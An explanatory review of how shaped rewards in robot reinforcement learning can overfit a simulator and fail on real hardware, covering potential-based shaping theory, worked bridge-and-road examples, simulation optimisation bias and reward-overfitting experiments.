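# Shaped rewards that overfit the training environment, and their failure to carry over from simulation to the real world

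## Shaped rewards, dynamics and the reality gap

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and for robots most of this training happens in a physics simulator. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward that a language model wrote and tuned in simulation for a four-legged robot. The robot ran at 1.83 metres per second in the simulator, but the same controller produced no forward progress on the real machine.

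The reward in that case was shaped, meaning that it included extra terms meant to guide learning towards the goal. Designers choose and weight such terms by watching the behaviour they produce in one environment. If another environment responds differently to the agent's actions, the same terms can steer training towards the wrong behaviour or stop helping. A failed trial outside the simulator is not enough to show that either has happened, because a controller trained with a good reward can also fail there.

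### States, actions and returns

The robot, a Unitree Go1, is small and has twelve motorised joints. Its task was to move forward at 2 metres per second on flat ground. The state s consists of the robot's joint angles and speeds, body tilt and body velocity at one moment. An action a is a set of target positions for the joints, which a simple low-level controller converts into motor torque. The dynamics, written T(s' | s, a), give the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. Changing the floor changes T, because the same backward push of the foot from the same posture drives the body forward on a rubber mat but makes the foot slide on ice.

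The agent's rule for choosing actions from states is its policy, π, in practice usually a neural network. After each action the agent receives a reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J_T(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The average is over the states that the policy reaches under T, so two environments with the same reward formula but different T can have different best policies.

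The task metric measures what the designer wants and is distinct from the reward used in training. For the Go1, Ma and colleagues measured forward speed and distance covered on a five-metre track.

### What shaping adds

The most faithful reward for the Go1 might be one point for reaching the end of the track and nothing otherwise. An untrained policy moves the joints more or less at random, so the robot falls over and, because this reward is sparse, every attempt scores zero. Learning algorithms improve a policy by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so they can't improve it when every attempt scores the same.

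The effect of removing reward shaping depends on the task. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, replaced the shaped reward in simulated benchmark tasks with a sparse one and scored the resulting policies on the unshaped task. A robot hand's score fell from 38,777 to 0, while a humanoid's fell only from 7,554 to 5,237. The shaped reward was one of several hand-made aids. When they removed the rule that ends an attempt when the object drops from the hand, the hand's score also fell to 0.

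A shaped reward adds a shaping term F to the task reward R, so the agent trains on R + F. The term may reward progress towards the goal, known features of successful behaviour, resemblance to a recorded movement, or visits to new states. Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most of the terms roboticists use are not potential-based. Roboticists therefore face a trade-off that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) treats as central to the field. Shaping makes a reward easier to learn from but may bias the objective, whereas a well-aligned sparse reward can be too hard to learn from.

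### A walking reward, term by term

*CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete reward function for a walking robot similar to the Go1. At every time step, the simulator computes the reward as a weighted sum of fourteen expressions, eight of which show the pattern.

| Term | Expression | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−‖v_cmd − v‖²/σ) | 1.0 | Match the commanded speed |
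| Turn tracking | exp(−(ω_cmd − ω)²/σ) | 0.5 | Match the commanded turning rate |
| Body tilt | ‖g_xy‖² | −0.2 | Stay upright |
| Body height | (h − 0.36)² | −1.0 | Neither crouch nor bounce |
| Roll and pitch rate | ‖ω_xy‖² | −0.05 | Keep the body from rocking |
| Torque | ‖τ‖² | −0.00001 | Avoid straining the motors |
| Action rate | ‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖² | −0.01 | Avoid jerky commands |
| Foot air time | Σ(t_air − 0.5) at touchdown | 1.0 | Take proper steps |

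Here g_xy is the sideways part of gravity in the robot's own frame, which is zero when the body is level. Only the two tracking terms express the task. The rest encode what engineers know about a good gait or protect the hardware, and there can be many of them. *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses a walking reward with 23 terms, 19 of which are penalties. *FT-WBC* (2026) has the same core terms for velocity tracking, torque and action rate.

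The tracking terms give less guidance than they appear to. In the human-written Go1 reward that Ma and colleagues reproduce, σ is 0.25. A robot that misses its target speed by 0.1 metres per second earns 96% of the maximum, and one that misses by 0.5 earns 37%. A robot standing still under a command of 2 metres per second earns about a ten-millionth, and shuffling forward slightly hardly changes that. The term is therefore nearly sparse for an untrained policy, even though it is formally dense. This probably explains why the designers of that reward raise the commanded speed gradually during training, and why the reward produced little progress when Ma and colleagues fixed the command at 2 metres per second from the start.

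The weights seem to come partly from work on earlier robots. Multiplying a whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so rewards of different overall size can be compared. When the weights of the Go1 reward are divided by 0.02, nine of the twelve exactly match those Yang and colleagues used for a different robot. The weights for body height, tilt and torque differ. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses several of the same values for three Unitree quadrupeds, but for a humanoid its torque weight is more than a thousand times smaller.

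The rest of reward design is trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the usual loop, in which designers propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams that answered its questions about how they designed their driving rewards had used some form of this loop. Each pass keeps whatever worked under the training dynamics, which are normally a simulator's. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) counts reward design among the causes of failure on real systems, because researchers design rewards for the simulator they have and miss cases that occur only outside it.

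### Simulation, the reality gap and domain randomisation

A simulation approximates the real dynamics T_r with a model T_s built from equations of motion, estimated parameters and numerical shortcuts. Researchers use simulation because thousands of robots can practise at once, faster than real time, and fall without damaging hardware.

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the physical world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) catalogue its sources in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Simulators usually treat links as perfectly rigid, reduce contact to a few points with idealised friction, let motors respond instantly, and ignore the drop in battery voltage under load. A policy can come to depend on these errors, and even exploit them, because nothing in training distinguishes them from real physics. Aljalbout and colleagues separate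 the reality gap from the performance gap, |J_s(π) − J_r(π)|, which is the difference between a given policy's return in simulation and in the real world. A cautious policy may have a small performance gap even in a poor simulator.

Domain randomisation is training across many versions of a simulator with varied physical parameters. Yang and colleagues, for example, draw the friction coefficient from between 0.1 and 1.25, scale motor strength by anything from 0.8 to 1.2, and change the body's mass by between −1 and +3 kilograms. The agent then looks for the policy with the best average return over the whole distribution p of dynamics:

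max over π of E_(T∼p)[ J_T(π) ]

Standard randomisation uses the same reward in every version of the simulation. It therefore requires the policy to work under more varied conditions but does not correct faults in the reward.

### Three failures under one name

Some rewards are already wrong in the original environment. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, scripted humanoids that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place earned scores comparable to those of the best trained policies on a standard walking or crawling reward. A change of dynamics can expose three further problems, and "the reward did not transfer" may refer to any of them.

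A policy may be brittle even when its reward is sound. In policy overfitting, the network learns movements that suit its training dynamics and few others. Yang and colleagues provide a clear example because they trained several controllers with the same reward and randomisation. They then tripled the simulated robot's body mass, far beyond the training range, and counted how often it could cover ten metres without falling. The plain policy succeeded in 0% of attempts. A policy with one additional input, an estimate of how far the joints' motion departed from a simple model of the robot, succeeded in 64.5%. The reward cannot explain that difference, although another reward might have improved both policies.

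Alternatively, the reward may favour the wrong behaviour under the new dynamics, even after retraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot walking on firm ground earns 1.0 per step for speed and loses 0.3 to the torque penalty, for a net 0.7. Standing still earns nothing and loses 0.02. A load that doubles the torque needed for either quadruples the penalty, because the penalty is quadratic. Walking then nets −0.2 and standing −0.08, so the best policy is to stand still, and more training would reinforce it. The designer still wants the robot to walk, and the load may be well within the motors' strength. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that such problems arise because designers check that a reward produces the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind. On a new type of terrain, optimising the same reward may produce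 behaviour the designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in the context of the environment for which it was written.

A shaped reward can also keep the right best policy but stop speeding up learning. The speed-tracking term can do this. Suppose an agent early in training soon stumbles forward on a grippy floor at a speed where the term starts to give reward, but doesn't reach that speed on a slippery floor. Brisk walking is still the best policy on both floors, but on the slippery one the agent gets almost no signal to guide it there. Ma and colleagues allow for a similar problem when they choose randomisation ranges, because too wide a range of friction is likely to include values at which the robot cannot learn the task under the given reward. Measures meant to help transfer can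 have the same effect. Morgenstein and Masetty (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that the constraints engineers impose to suit the real robot can hamper exploration in simulation.

In an experiment with a fixed training budget, a reward that favors the wrong policy and one that favors the right policy but doesn't guide training to it look alike. Both can appear as reward overfitting, in which a reward that did well in the environment it was tuned in does worse than some other reward in a new environment, even after retraining. One way to tell them apart is to take a policy known to be good in the new environment and compare its return under the suspect reward with that of the poor policy that training produced. If the poor policy scores higher, the reward favors the wrong behavior. If the good policy scores higher, the reward failed to guide training to it.

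### Transferring a policy and transferring a reward

Policy transfer means training a policy in one environment and running it in another without retraining. Reward transfer means using a reward made in one environment to train a new policy in another. Most robotics papers report policy transfer, since the purpose of simulation is to avoid training on the physical robot.

A policy-transfer trial can reveal that a policy has overfitted, but it involves no learning under the new dynamics, so it cannot show what the reward would have taught there. For example, when the Go1 made no progress, Ma and colleagues had not retrained it on the hardware, so the result leaves open whether the same reward would have produced a usable gait on a real floor. The reward may still have contributed to the failure, since it determines which of many possible gaits the policy learns in simulation. *Embodiment-conditioned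 Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) describes a separate, smoother reward for policies that will fly on real aircraft, which weakens the incentive to chase small tracking errors in simulation. This change is meant to make the policy sturdier, and its success would reveal little about how either reward performs when an agent trains on the aircraft itself.

Reward transfer can reveal both of the reward's own failures. The new policy learns under the new dynamics, so a mismatch with the old dynamics can't explain poor performance. The experimenter must score the policy by the task metric, because a policy trained on a misdirected reward will still score well on that reward. The experimenter must also compare it with a policy trained in the same new environment on a different reward, because that environment may just be harder.

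On physical robots this is laborious but feasible. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot, though these compared algorithms and system design, not rewards. Another difficulty is that the reward must be computable outside the simulator. Simulated rewards often use exact collision data that no sensor supplies, and Yang and colleagues note that their real robot cannot measure its forward velocity without a separate estimator. Speed tracking, the largest positive term in their walking reward, depends on that velocity.

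## What theory says about shaping when the dynamics change

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the dynamics, so new dynamics cannot turn such a shaping term against the task. They also showed that no other kind of added term is safe in every environment. Both results concern the best policy, not how quickly an agent finds it, and this distinction is important when a reward moves from a simulator to the real world.

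### A bridge and a road

A small invented example illustrates most of the theory. An agent starts at a fork and earns 10 points on entering the goal. One route crosses a bridge and takes two steps (start to bridge, bridge to goal), while the other follows a road and takes three. With a discount of γ = 0.9 for each step after the first, the 10 points are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 by the bridge and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 by the road. In the simulator the bridge always holds, so it is the better route. In reality it collapses half the time once the agent is on it, and the episode ends in the river with no points. The bridge route is then worth 4.5 on average, while the road is still worth 8.1.

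The plain task reward is sound in both the simulator and reality. An agent trained in the simulator will choose the bridge when it acts in reality, which is a failure of policy transfer, but it will learn to take the road if it retrains there.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 5 points for stepping onto the bridge, because it makes simulated agents learn that route sooner. In the simulator, the bridge now returns 14 and the other route 8.1. The bonus only encourages what the agent should do there anyway, so testing in the simulator won't reveal a problem. In reality, the bridge returns 4.5 + 5 = 9.5, which is still more than 8.1. Even an agent that retrains there with unlimited time and a perfect learning algorithm will choose the bridge and end up in the river half the time. Any bonus above 3.6, the difference between the routes' real returns without the bonus, has this effect.

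Domain randomisation would not help. If the designer varied the bridge's failure rate evenly between 0 and 100% during training, the average return with the bonus would again be 9.5.

### Why potentials cancel

Potential-based shaping starts from a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. The shaping term for a move from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives back the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode that runs through s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

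[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, at the same discount. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After N steps all that remains is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero as N grows. If the task does end, the first part is zero provided the final state has zero potential. Either way the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, an amount fixed before the agent has done anything. For every policy π and all dynamics T, therefore,

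J_T(π) with shaping = J_T(π) without shaping − Φ(s₀)

If episodes begin in different states, the constant is the average potential of the starting states, which does not depend on the policy. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by this same amount, so it preserves the entire ranking of policies. It also lowers Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, by Φ(s) for every action, so the differences between actions in a state do not change.

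The cancellation does not depend on the dynamics T, because it happens along each path the agent follows. It therefore holds for any mixture of paths, whether they come from a simulator or the real world.

Suppose the designer replaces the bonus with a potential of 5 on the bridge and zero everywhere else. Stepping onto the bridge earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving it, whether for the goal or the river, brings a penalty of 5, which is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the gain. The bridge and the road therefore still return 9 and 8.1 in the simulator, and 4.5 and 8.1 in reality. An untrained agent in the simulator is still encouraged towards the bridge early on, but an agent that retrains in reality learns to take the road.

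Older shaping schemes lacked this deduction for leaving a state. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts the standard cautionary case from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning cyclist for progress towards a goal. The agent rode in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced well-known faults of this kind to rewards that are not differences of potentials, and gave ways of building potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals. Under their scheme, individual steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, but Bahrpeyma points out that no policy can raise its total by looping.

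### The converse, and what knowledge of the dynamics buys

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant or adding a difference of potentials is harmless, but any other change, according to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For any shaping term outside the potential-based family, there is some environment in which the best policy for the shaped reward is not the best policy for the task. The term may still be harmless in the environment the designer is working in, as the bonus of 5 was in the simulator.

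If the bridge fails with probability p, the bridge route returns 9(1 − p) without shaping, which beats the road as long as p is below 0.1. A bonus of b moves that threshold to 0.1 + b/9. With a bonus of 5, the wrong route has the higher shaped return whenever p is between 0.1 and about 0.66. A bonus of 0.5 narrows that range to between 0.1 and about 0.16, and a small penalty creates a similar range just below 0.1, so only a bonus of zero makes the right route score higher at every failure rate.

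A designer who knows the dynamics has much more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by describing every reward change that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. The bridge remains the best route in the simulator with any bonus above −0.9, and the road remains the best route in reality with any bonus below 3.6. A bonus of 2 would therefore preserve the best route in both, but a designer with access only to the simulator cannot discover the upper limit.

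The guarantee doesn't cover the torque penalty in a walking reward, because the penalty subtracts reward at every step and nothing later adds it back. A heavier load could therefore make standing still the best policy in the earlier walking example.

Some researchers have tried to keep arbitrary bonuses and cancel their effect on the best policy by other means. One method in Bahrpeyma's review, generalised reward matching, subtracts every bonus before the episode ends. On the bridge, it could add 5 points on entry and subtract 5/0.9, or about 5.56, on the next step, whatever happened there, so that the discounted total is zero, as with a potential. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same requires that the full amount is subtracted by the end of the episode and that no correction depends on future bonuses.

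In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from any advice a person gives, and claimed that the best policy would stay the same. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, by proof and by experiment, that the method can change it. The correction that restored the guarantee also removed much of the method's benefit in their tests, as Bahrpeyma reports. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from the bias.

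### Final states and matching discounts

The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for entering the first state and 109 for entering the second. The shaped reward is higher for the wrong state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

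Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final transition, but that only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can differ in potential in the same way. Setting the potential of the last state to zero solves the problem. This applies to any state where an episode stops, even if a time limit ended it. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

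An error here can stay hidden until the dynamics change. Suppose the designer bases the potential on closeness to the goal, sets it to zero at the goal, and gives the river a potential of 10 because it runs beside the goal. The simulated bridge never collapses, so no simulated episode ends in the river and the shaping works as intended. In reality, half the bridge attempts end in the river, each with a leftover of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. This raises the bridge route's average return from 4.5 to 8.55, just above the road's 8.1. A walking robot presents the same risk, because a fall usually ends the episode and a simulator with too much grip produces few of the falls that happen on a slippery floor.

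The discount in the shaping term must also match the one in the agent's return. Leaving it out and rewarding the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to every step, which rewards the agent for time spent in states with high potential. A potential of 5 on the bridge would then add 5 on entry and subtract only 4.5 after discounting on exit. The surplus of 0.5 is too small to change the choice of route, but with a potential above 36 the surplus exceeds 3.6, which is enough to make the agent choose the bridge again.

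### The simulator's value function as a potential

Equally safe potentials can differ in how useful they are. A potential of 5 on the bridge is as safe as one of 5 on the road, but the two push an agent that has just started learning in opposite directions. Course slides from Brown University (2024) recommend a potential close to V*(s), the best policy's expected return from state s. With V* itself as the potential, the best action in every state earns an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action earns less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses correctly.

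However, V* depends on the dynamics. In the simulator, it is 9 at the start, 10 on the bridge, and 9 and 10 on the two stretches of road. It is zero at the goal and in the river, where episodes end. If the designer uses these values as the potential, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for stepping onto the bridge and 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 for stepping onto the road, which correctly favors the bridge in the simulator.

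Both first steps earn the same rewards in reality as in simulation, so the shaped reward at first steers the agent to the bridge. This is corrected only when the bridge collapses and the agent loses the bridge's potential of 10, with no goal reward to offset it. On average the bridge route returns −4.5 and the road −0.9, so the road is better by 3.6 points, as it is under the plain task reward, but the agent has to fall into the river to learn this. A potential made from the real values would have given −3.6 for the first step onto the bridge and 0 for the first step onto the road, steering the agent to the road before any fall.

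Wiewiora explained in 2003 why the effect of such bad advice fades. In a learner that keeps a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the unshaped table at Φ instead of zero, as long as the learner picks actions by comparing their values within a state. The simulator's value function therefore acts as a first guess, which experience then overwrites. According to slides from Brown University, a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy is unchanged. On a physical robot, however, each correction may require a fall, and training may end before the values are corrected.

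### When a reward stores the old dynamics

The cancellation requires the shaping term to read the state that the agent actually reached. A reward can lose this property without any visible change in the simulator. Define the advantage of an action as the amount by which it falls short of the best available action,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Each action in the simulator has only one possible outcome, so the advantages equal the shaped rewards just calculated: 0 for the bridge, −0.9 for the road, and 0 for every later step. Suppose the designer saves these numbers in a table with one entry for each state and action, then trains new agents using the table as the reward. In the simulator, this reward is identical to the shaped reward.

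In the real world, the live potential and the table give different rewards when the bridge collapses. The live potential subtracts 10 points for a fall. The table has only one entry for crossing from the bridge, so the agent receives 0 whether it reaches the goal or falls into the river. With the table, the bridge therefore returns 0 and the road −0.9, however long the agent trains.

| Reward | Simulator: bridge / road | Reality: bridge / road | Best route in reality under this reward |
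|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 9 / 8.1 | 4.5 / 8.1 | Road |
| Bonus of 5 for entering the bridge | 14 / 8.1 | 9.5 / 8.1 | Bridge |
| Potential of 5 on the bridge | 9 / 8.1 | 4.5 / 8.1 | Road |
| Simulator's value function as potential | 0 / −0.9 | −4.5 / −0.9 | Road, after early misdirection |
| Simulator's advantages stored in a table | 0 / −0.9 | 0 / −0.9 | Bridge |

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in general form. If the old dynamics are deterministic, a shaped reward that depends only on s and a must contain the old transition function:

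r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

When the environment moves the agent somewhere other than T(s, a), the shaping formula adds the potential of a state the agent never entered. The potential subtracted at the next step belongs to a different state, so the two terms no longer cancel and the sum stops telescoping. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it scores each action by what was best in the training environment. Their alternative is a disentangled reward, whose best policy stays correct under every set of dynamics considered.

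The warning is worded to apply to shaped rewards in general, including those that take s′ as an input, but the example doesn't support so broad a claim. After the dynamics change, the 1999 theorem still covers a reward that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the state actually reached, even if Φ came from the old environment. The danger arises when the reward is computed from an s′ predicted from s and a instead of the observed s′.

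### Where the guarantee lapses in deep reinforcement learning

The theorem describes a decision problem and does not cover the components that deep reinforcement learning adds. Bahrpeyma's review goes through the mismatches between the two. Many arise because the potential changes during training, for example when it is the agent's own current estimate of V*. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the shaping terms can still cancel under such changes if the term at step k is γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s). The potential value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is then the same one used when it entered.

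Many algorithms break that pairing by storing past transitions in a replay buffer and learning from them repeatedly. Suppose the bridge had a potential of 5 when the agent crossed it, and training later raises that potential to 8. If the software updates the reward for arriving at the bridge but not the penalty for leaving, then after discounting, arriving adds 7.2 and leaving subtracts 4.5, which leaves a spurious bonus of 2.7.

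Updating both terms together restores the cancellation for the moment, but the rewards shift again at the next revision, so the network's training target keeps changing. Keeping the original rewards preserves an accurate record but mixes potentials of different ages in each batch of training data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study showing which of these problems matters most in practice. The uncertainty already affects published guarantees. In 2026 Müller and Kudenko described a potential learned from a vision-language model's preferences. They recompute stored rewards as the potential changes, and argued that their method preserves the best policy. Bahrpeyma could not confirm this from their description of the recomputation.

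Learning the potential with a neural network brings back the problem of final states, because the network may not output zero there unless the programmer forces it to. Taking the potential from the agent's value estimate also creates a feedback loop, because the agent trains that estimate on the shaped reward. Researchers have analysed this loop for tables of values, but not for the neural networks with replay that roboticists use. Algorithms that add up several steps of reward before updating can mix old and new potentials in one sum. Algorithms that continually rescale the combined reward can change the balance between the task reward and the shaping.

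Adding even a constant to the potential can affect learning. Suppose the potential is 10 in every state except the final ones, where it is 0. Shaping then subtracts 1 point on each ordinary step and 10 on the last. The discounted total is −10 on either route, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change. But when a learner reaches the goal for the first time, the deduction on the last step cancels the 10 points for reaching it, so the learner gets 0 for the step that completed the task. Müller and Kudenko reported in 2025 that shifts of this kind measurably change how well potential-based shaping works in deep reinforcement learning. A potential tuned in a simulator may therefore have succeeded partly because its offset suited the rewards and starting values there.

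These are gaps in the proof, and an implementation it doesn't cover may still work well, so the effect on a particular robot has to be tested. The proof also doesn't establish whether shaping helps at all. Bahrpeyma cites partial results on that question, including one from 2003 by Laud and DeJong. Laud and DeJong interpret shaping as a way to reduce the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, and prove that learning can be much faster when that number is small. A change of dynamics can increase the number again without changing the best policy.

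### Simulation optimisation bias

Everything so far assumes that the agent or the designer knows the expected returns. In practice, they estimate these returns from a limited number of simulated runs and keep whatever scored best. The best score is then too high on average, even if the simulator is right on average.

Let Ĵ(π) be the estimated return of policy π, and suppose each estimate is unbiased, so that its average over many repetitions is the true J(π). The highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular policy. Taking averages on both sides gives

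E[ max over π of Ĵ(π) ] ≥ max over π of J(π)

The winning policy's true return cannot exceed the right-hand side, so its estimated score is, on average, at least as high as its true return. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, call the excess "simulation optimisation bias". They warn that policy search on a slightly faulty simulator can easily maximise this bias, producing behaviour that exploits modelling errors and could damage the robot.

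Suppose the designer has a better simulator that generates bridges at random, half of them sound and half rotten. The agent must choose a route without knowing which kind it faces, so the bridge's true expected return is 4.5. If the designer trains on one random bridge, half the time it is sound and the agent picks the bridge, with an estimated return of 9. Otherwise the agent picks the road, which returns 8.1. The estimated return of the chosen route averages 8.55, but its true return averages only 6.3. With four random bridges, the agent picks the bridge only if all four are sound, which has a probability of 1/16. The average estimate falls to 8.16 and the average true return rises to 7.88, so the average overestimate shrinks from 2.25 to 0.28.

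*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, describes the bias as always optimistic and as shrinking, on average, as the number of simulated environments grows. This is an argument for domain randomisation that doesn't depend on making any single simulator more accurate. The 2018 method estimates an upper bound on the bias and stops training once the predicted transferability is good enough.

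Training on randomised simulations works only if the real world resembles a draw from the randomised distribution. If the real bridge collapses but every simulated bridge is sound, training on a thousand simulated bridges will drive the bias to zero without revealing the collapse. Muratore and colleagues also cite a hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the best solutions in simulation often rely on the phenomena it models worst. If so, searching harder for high scores in simulation makes the mismatch worse.

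Selecting a reward introduces the same bias as selecting a policy. Suppose a designer, or a language model writing reward code, proposes several shaped rewards, trains a policy with each in the simulator, and keeps the reward whose policy scores highest on the task metric. Each score reflects both the reward's general quality and luck, which comes from the training run's random seed and from how well the reward happens to suit this simulator. If the candidates are equally good and the luck follows a normal distribution, the winner's score will on average be too high by about 1.0 standard deviation with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16, and 2.5 with 100.

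Repeating the winner's training with new seeds would expose the first kind of luck but not the second, since every repetition uses the same simulator. The winner's advantage may therefore look reliable until the dynamics change. If the 16 candidates are equally good and their luck in the new environment is independent of their luck in the old one, a different candidate will rank first there 15 times out of 16. An experimenter who ran each reward once could easily mistake this change in ranking for a flaw in the original winner.

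Selection is still useful. If general quality and luck each vary across candidates with a standard deviation of one unit, the winner of 16 scores about 2.5 units above average. Half of that lead comes from luck, and only the half that comes from quality should carry over. A search helps most when candidates differ widely and each score comes from many training runs in varied simulators.

The harm a reward search can do depends on which rewards it can propose. If it chooses only among valid potentials, it may pick one that guides learning poorly in the new environment, but it cannot change which policy is best. If it can propose any bonus or penalty, it may settle on the equivalent of 5 points for stepping onto the bridge. Current practice is closer to the second case. Bahrpeyma counted 21 entries for methods that revise an added shaping term during training. None of them both selected the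 term by measured performance and guaranteed that the best policy stayed exactly the same, although the theory does not rule out doing both.

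## Experiments with rewards designed by trial and error

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the reward that a perfect search would find. They judge a reward by how well an agent does on the task metric M while it learns from that reward:

r* = argmax over r of E_(T∼p)[ M(h) ]

Here h is the agent's whole history under reward r and dynamics T, including its early mistakes, and p is the distribution of environments in which the designer wants the agent to do well. The best reward therefore depends on the learner and the environments as well as the task. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) later measured how strongly this choice depends on the learner and, in a smaller check, on the environment.

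### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Both teams used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. On each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating removes hunger for one step but fails if the agent is thirsty. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step. The task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not raise it directly. The locations of the food and water vary between agents but stay fixed while an agent learns.

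A reward in this world is a list of four numbers, one for each state in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1].

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards on a 6 × 6 grid, giving each agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. Under this reward, a hungry agent receives 0.04 less when it is also thirsty, which encourages it to drink. Only a narrow range of penalties beat the best reward that ignored thirst, and 0.04 worked best. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but they rewarded that state so much that the agents ate too little.

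Even the best reward that gave a positive number for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly, although it matches the metric exactly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this reward fails to prompt exploration. Their agents start with value estimates near zero, so a small negative reward on each hungry step makes the actions an agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't.

This search protected the winning reward from overfitting by varying the corners, so that the reward had to work with food both near and far, and by giving each reward the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best. A designer working by hand usually tests far fewer combinations. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, searched for rewards in the same gridworld by evolving small programs, and suggest that such searches are particularly useful when environments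 vary, change over time or leave the agent little time to learn.

### A definition of reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. Let M(r, d) be the expected task metric of the policy that an agent learns from reward r in context d. Let D₁ be the contexts in which the designer tuned the reward, and D the wider range in which it might be used. Reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

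E_(d∼D₁)[ M(r₁, d) ] > E_(d∼D₁)[ M(r₂, d) ]

E_(d∼D)[ M(r₁, d) ] < E_(d∼D)[ M(r₂, d) ]

Under this definition, r₁ overfits if it performs better than another reward in the learning contexts where the designer tuned it, but worse overall. The definition adapts the usual one for supervised learning, with rewards in place of hypotheses and learning contexts in place of data. Because a context includes the environment, the definition covers a reward tuned in a faulty simulator, as well as one tuned to a particular learning rate. It sets no minimum size for either difference in performance, so even a trivial reversal counts. It also does not distinguish a reward that favours the wrong policy from one that teaches the right policy slowly.

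### The same rewards under different learners

To see how often rankings change, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that obviously teach the agent to stay by the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of action values, and scored each reward by the number of steps its agents spent fed over all 2,000 training episodes. The score reflects how fast an agent learns as well as what it ends up doing. They repeated the experiment with other discount factors and another learning rate.

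The rankings barely agreed. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12 in the four comparisons. At 0.12, about 56% of pairs of rewards are in the same order in both contexts, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The true agreement is probably somewhat higher, because averaging only ten runs per reward leaves some noise, which lowers the correlations towards zero.

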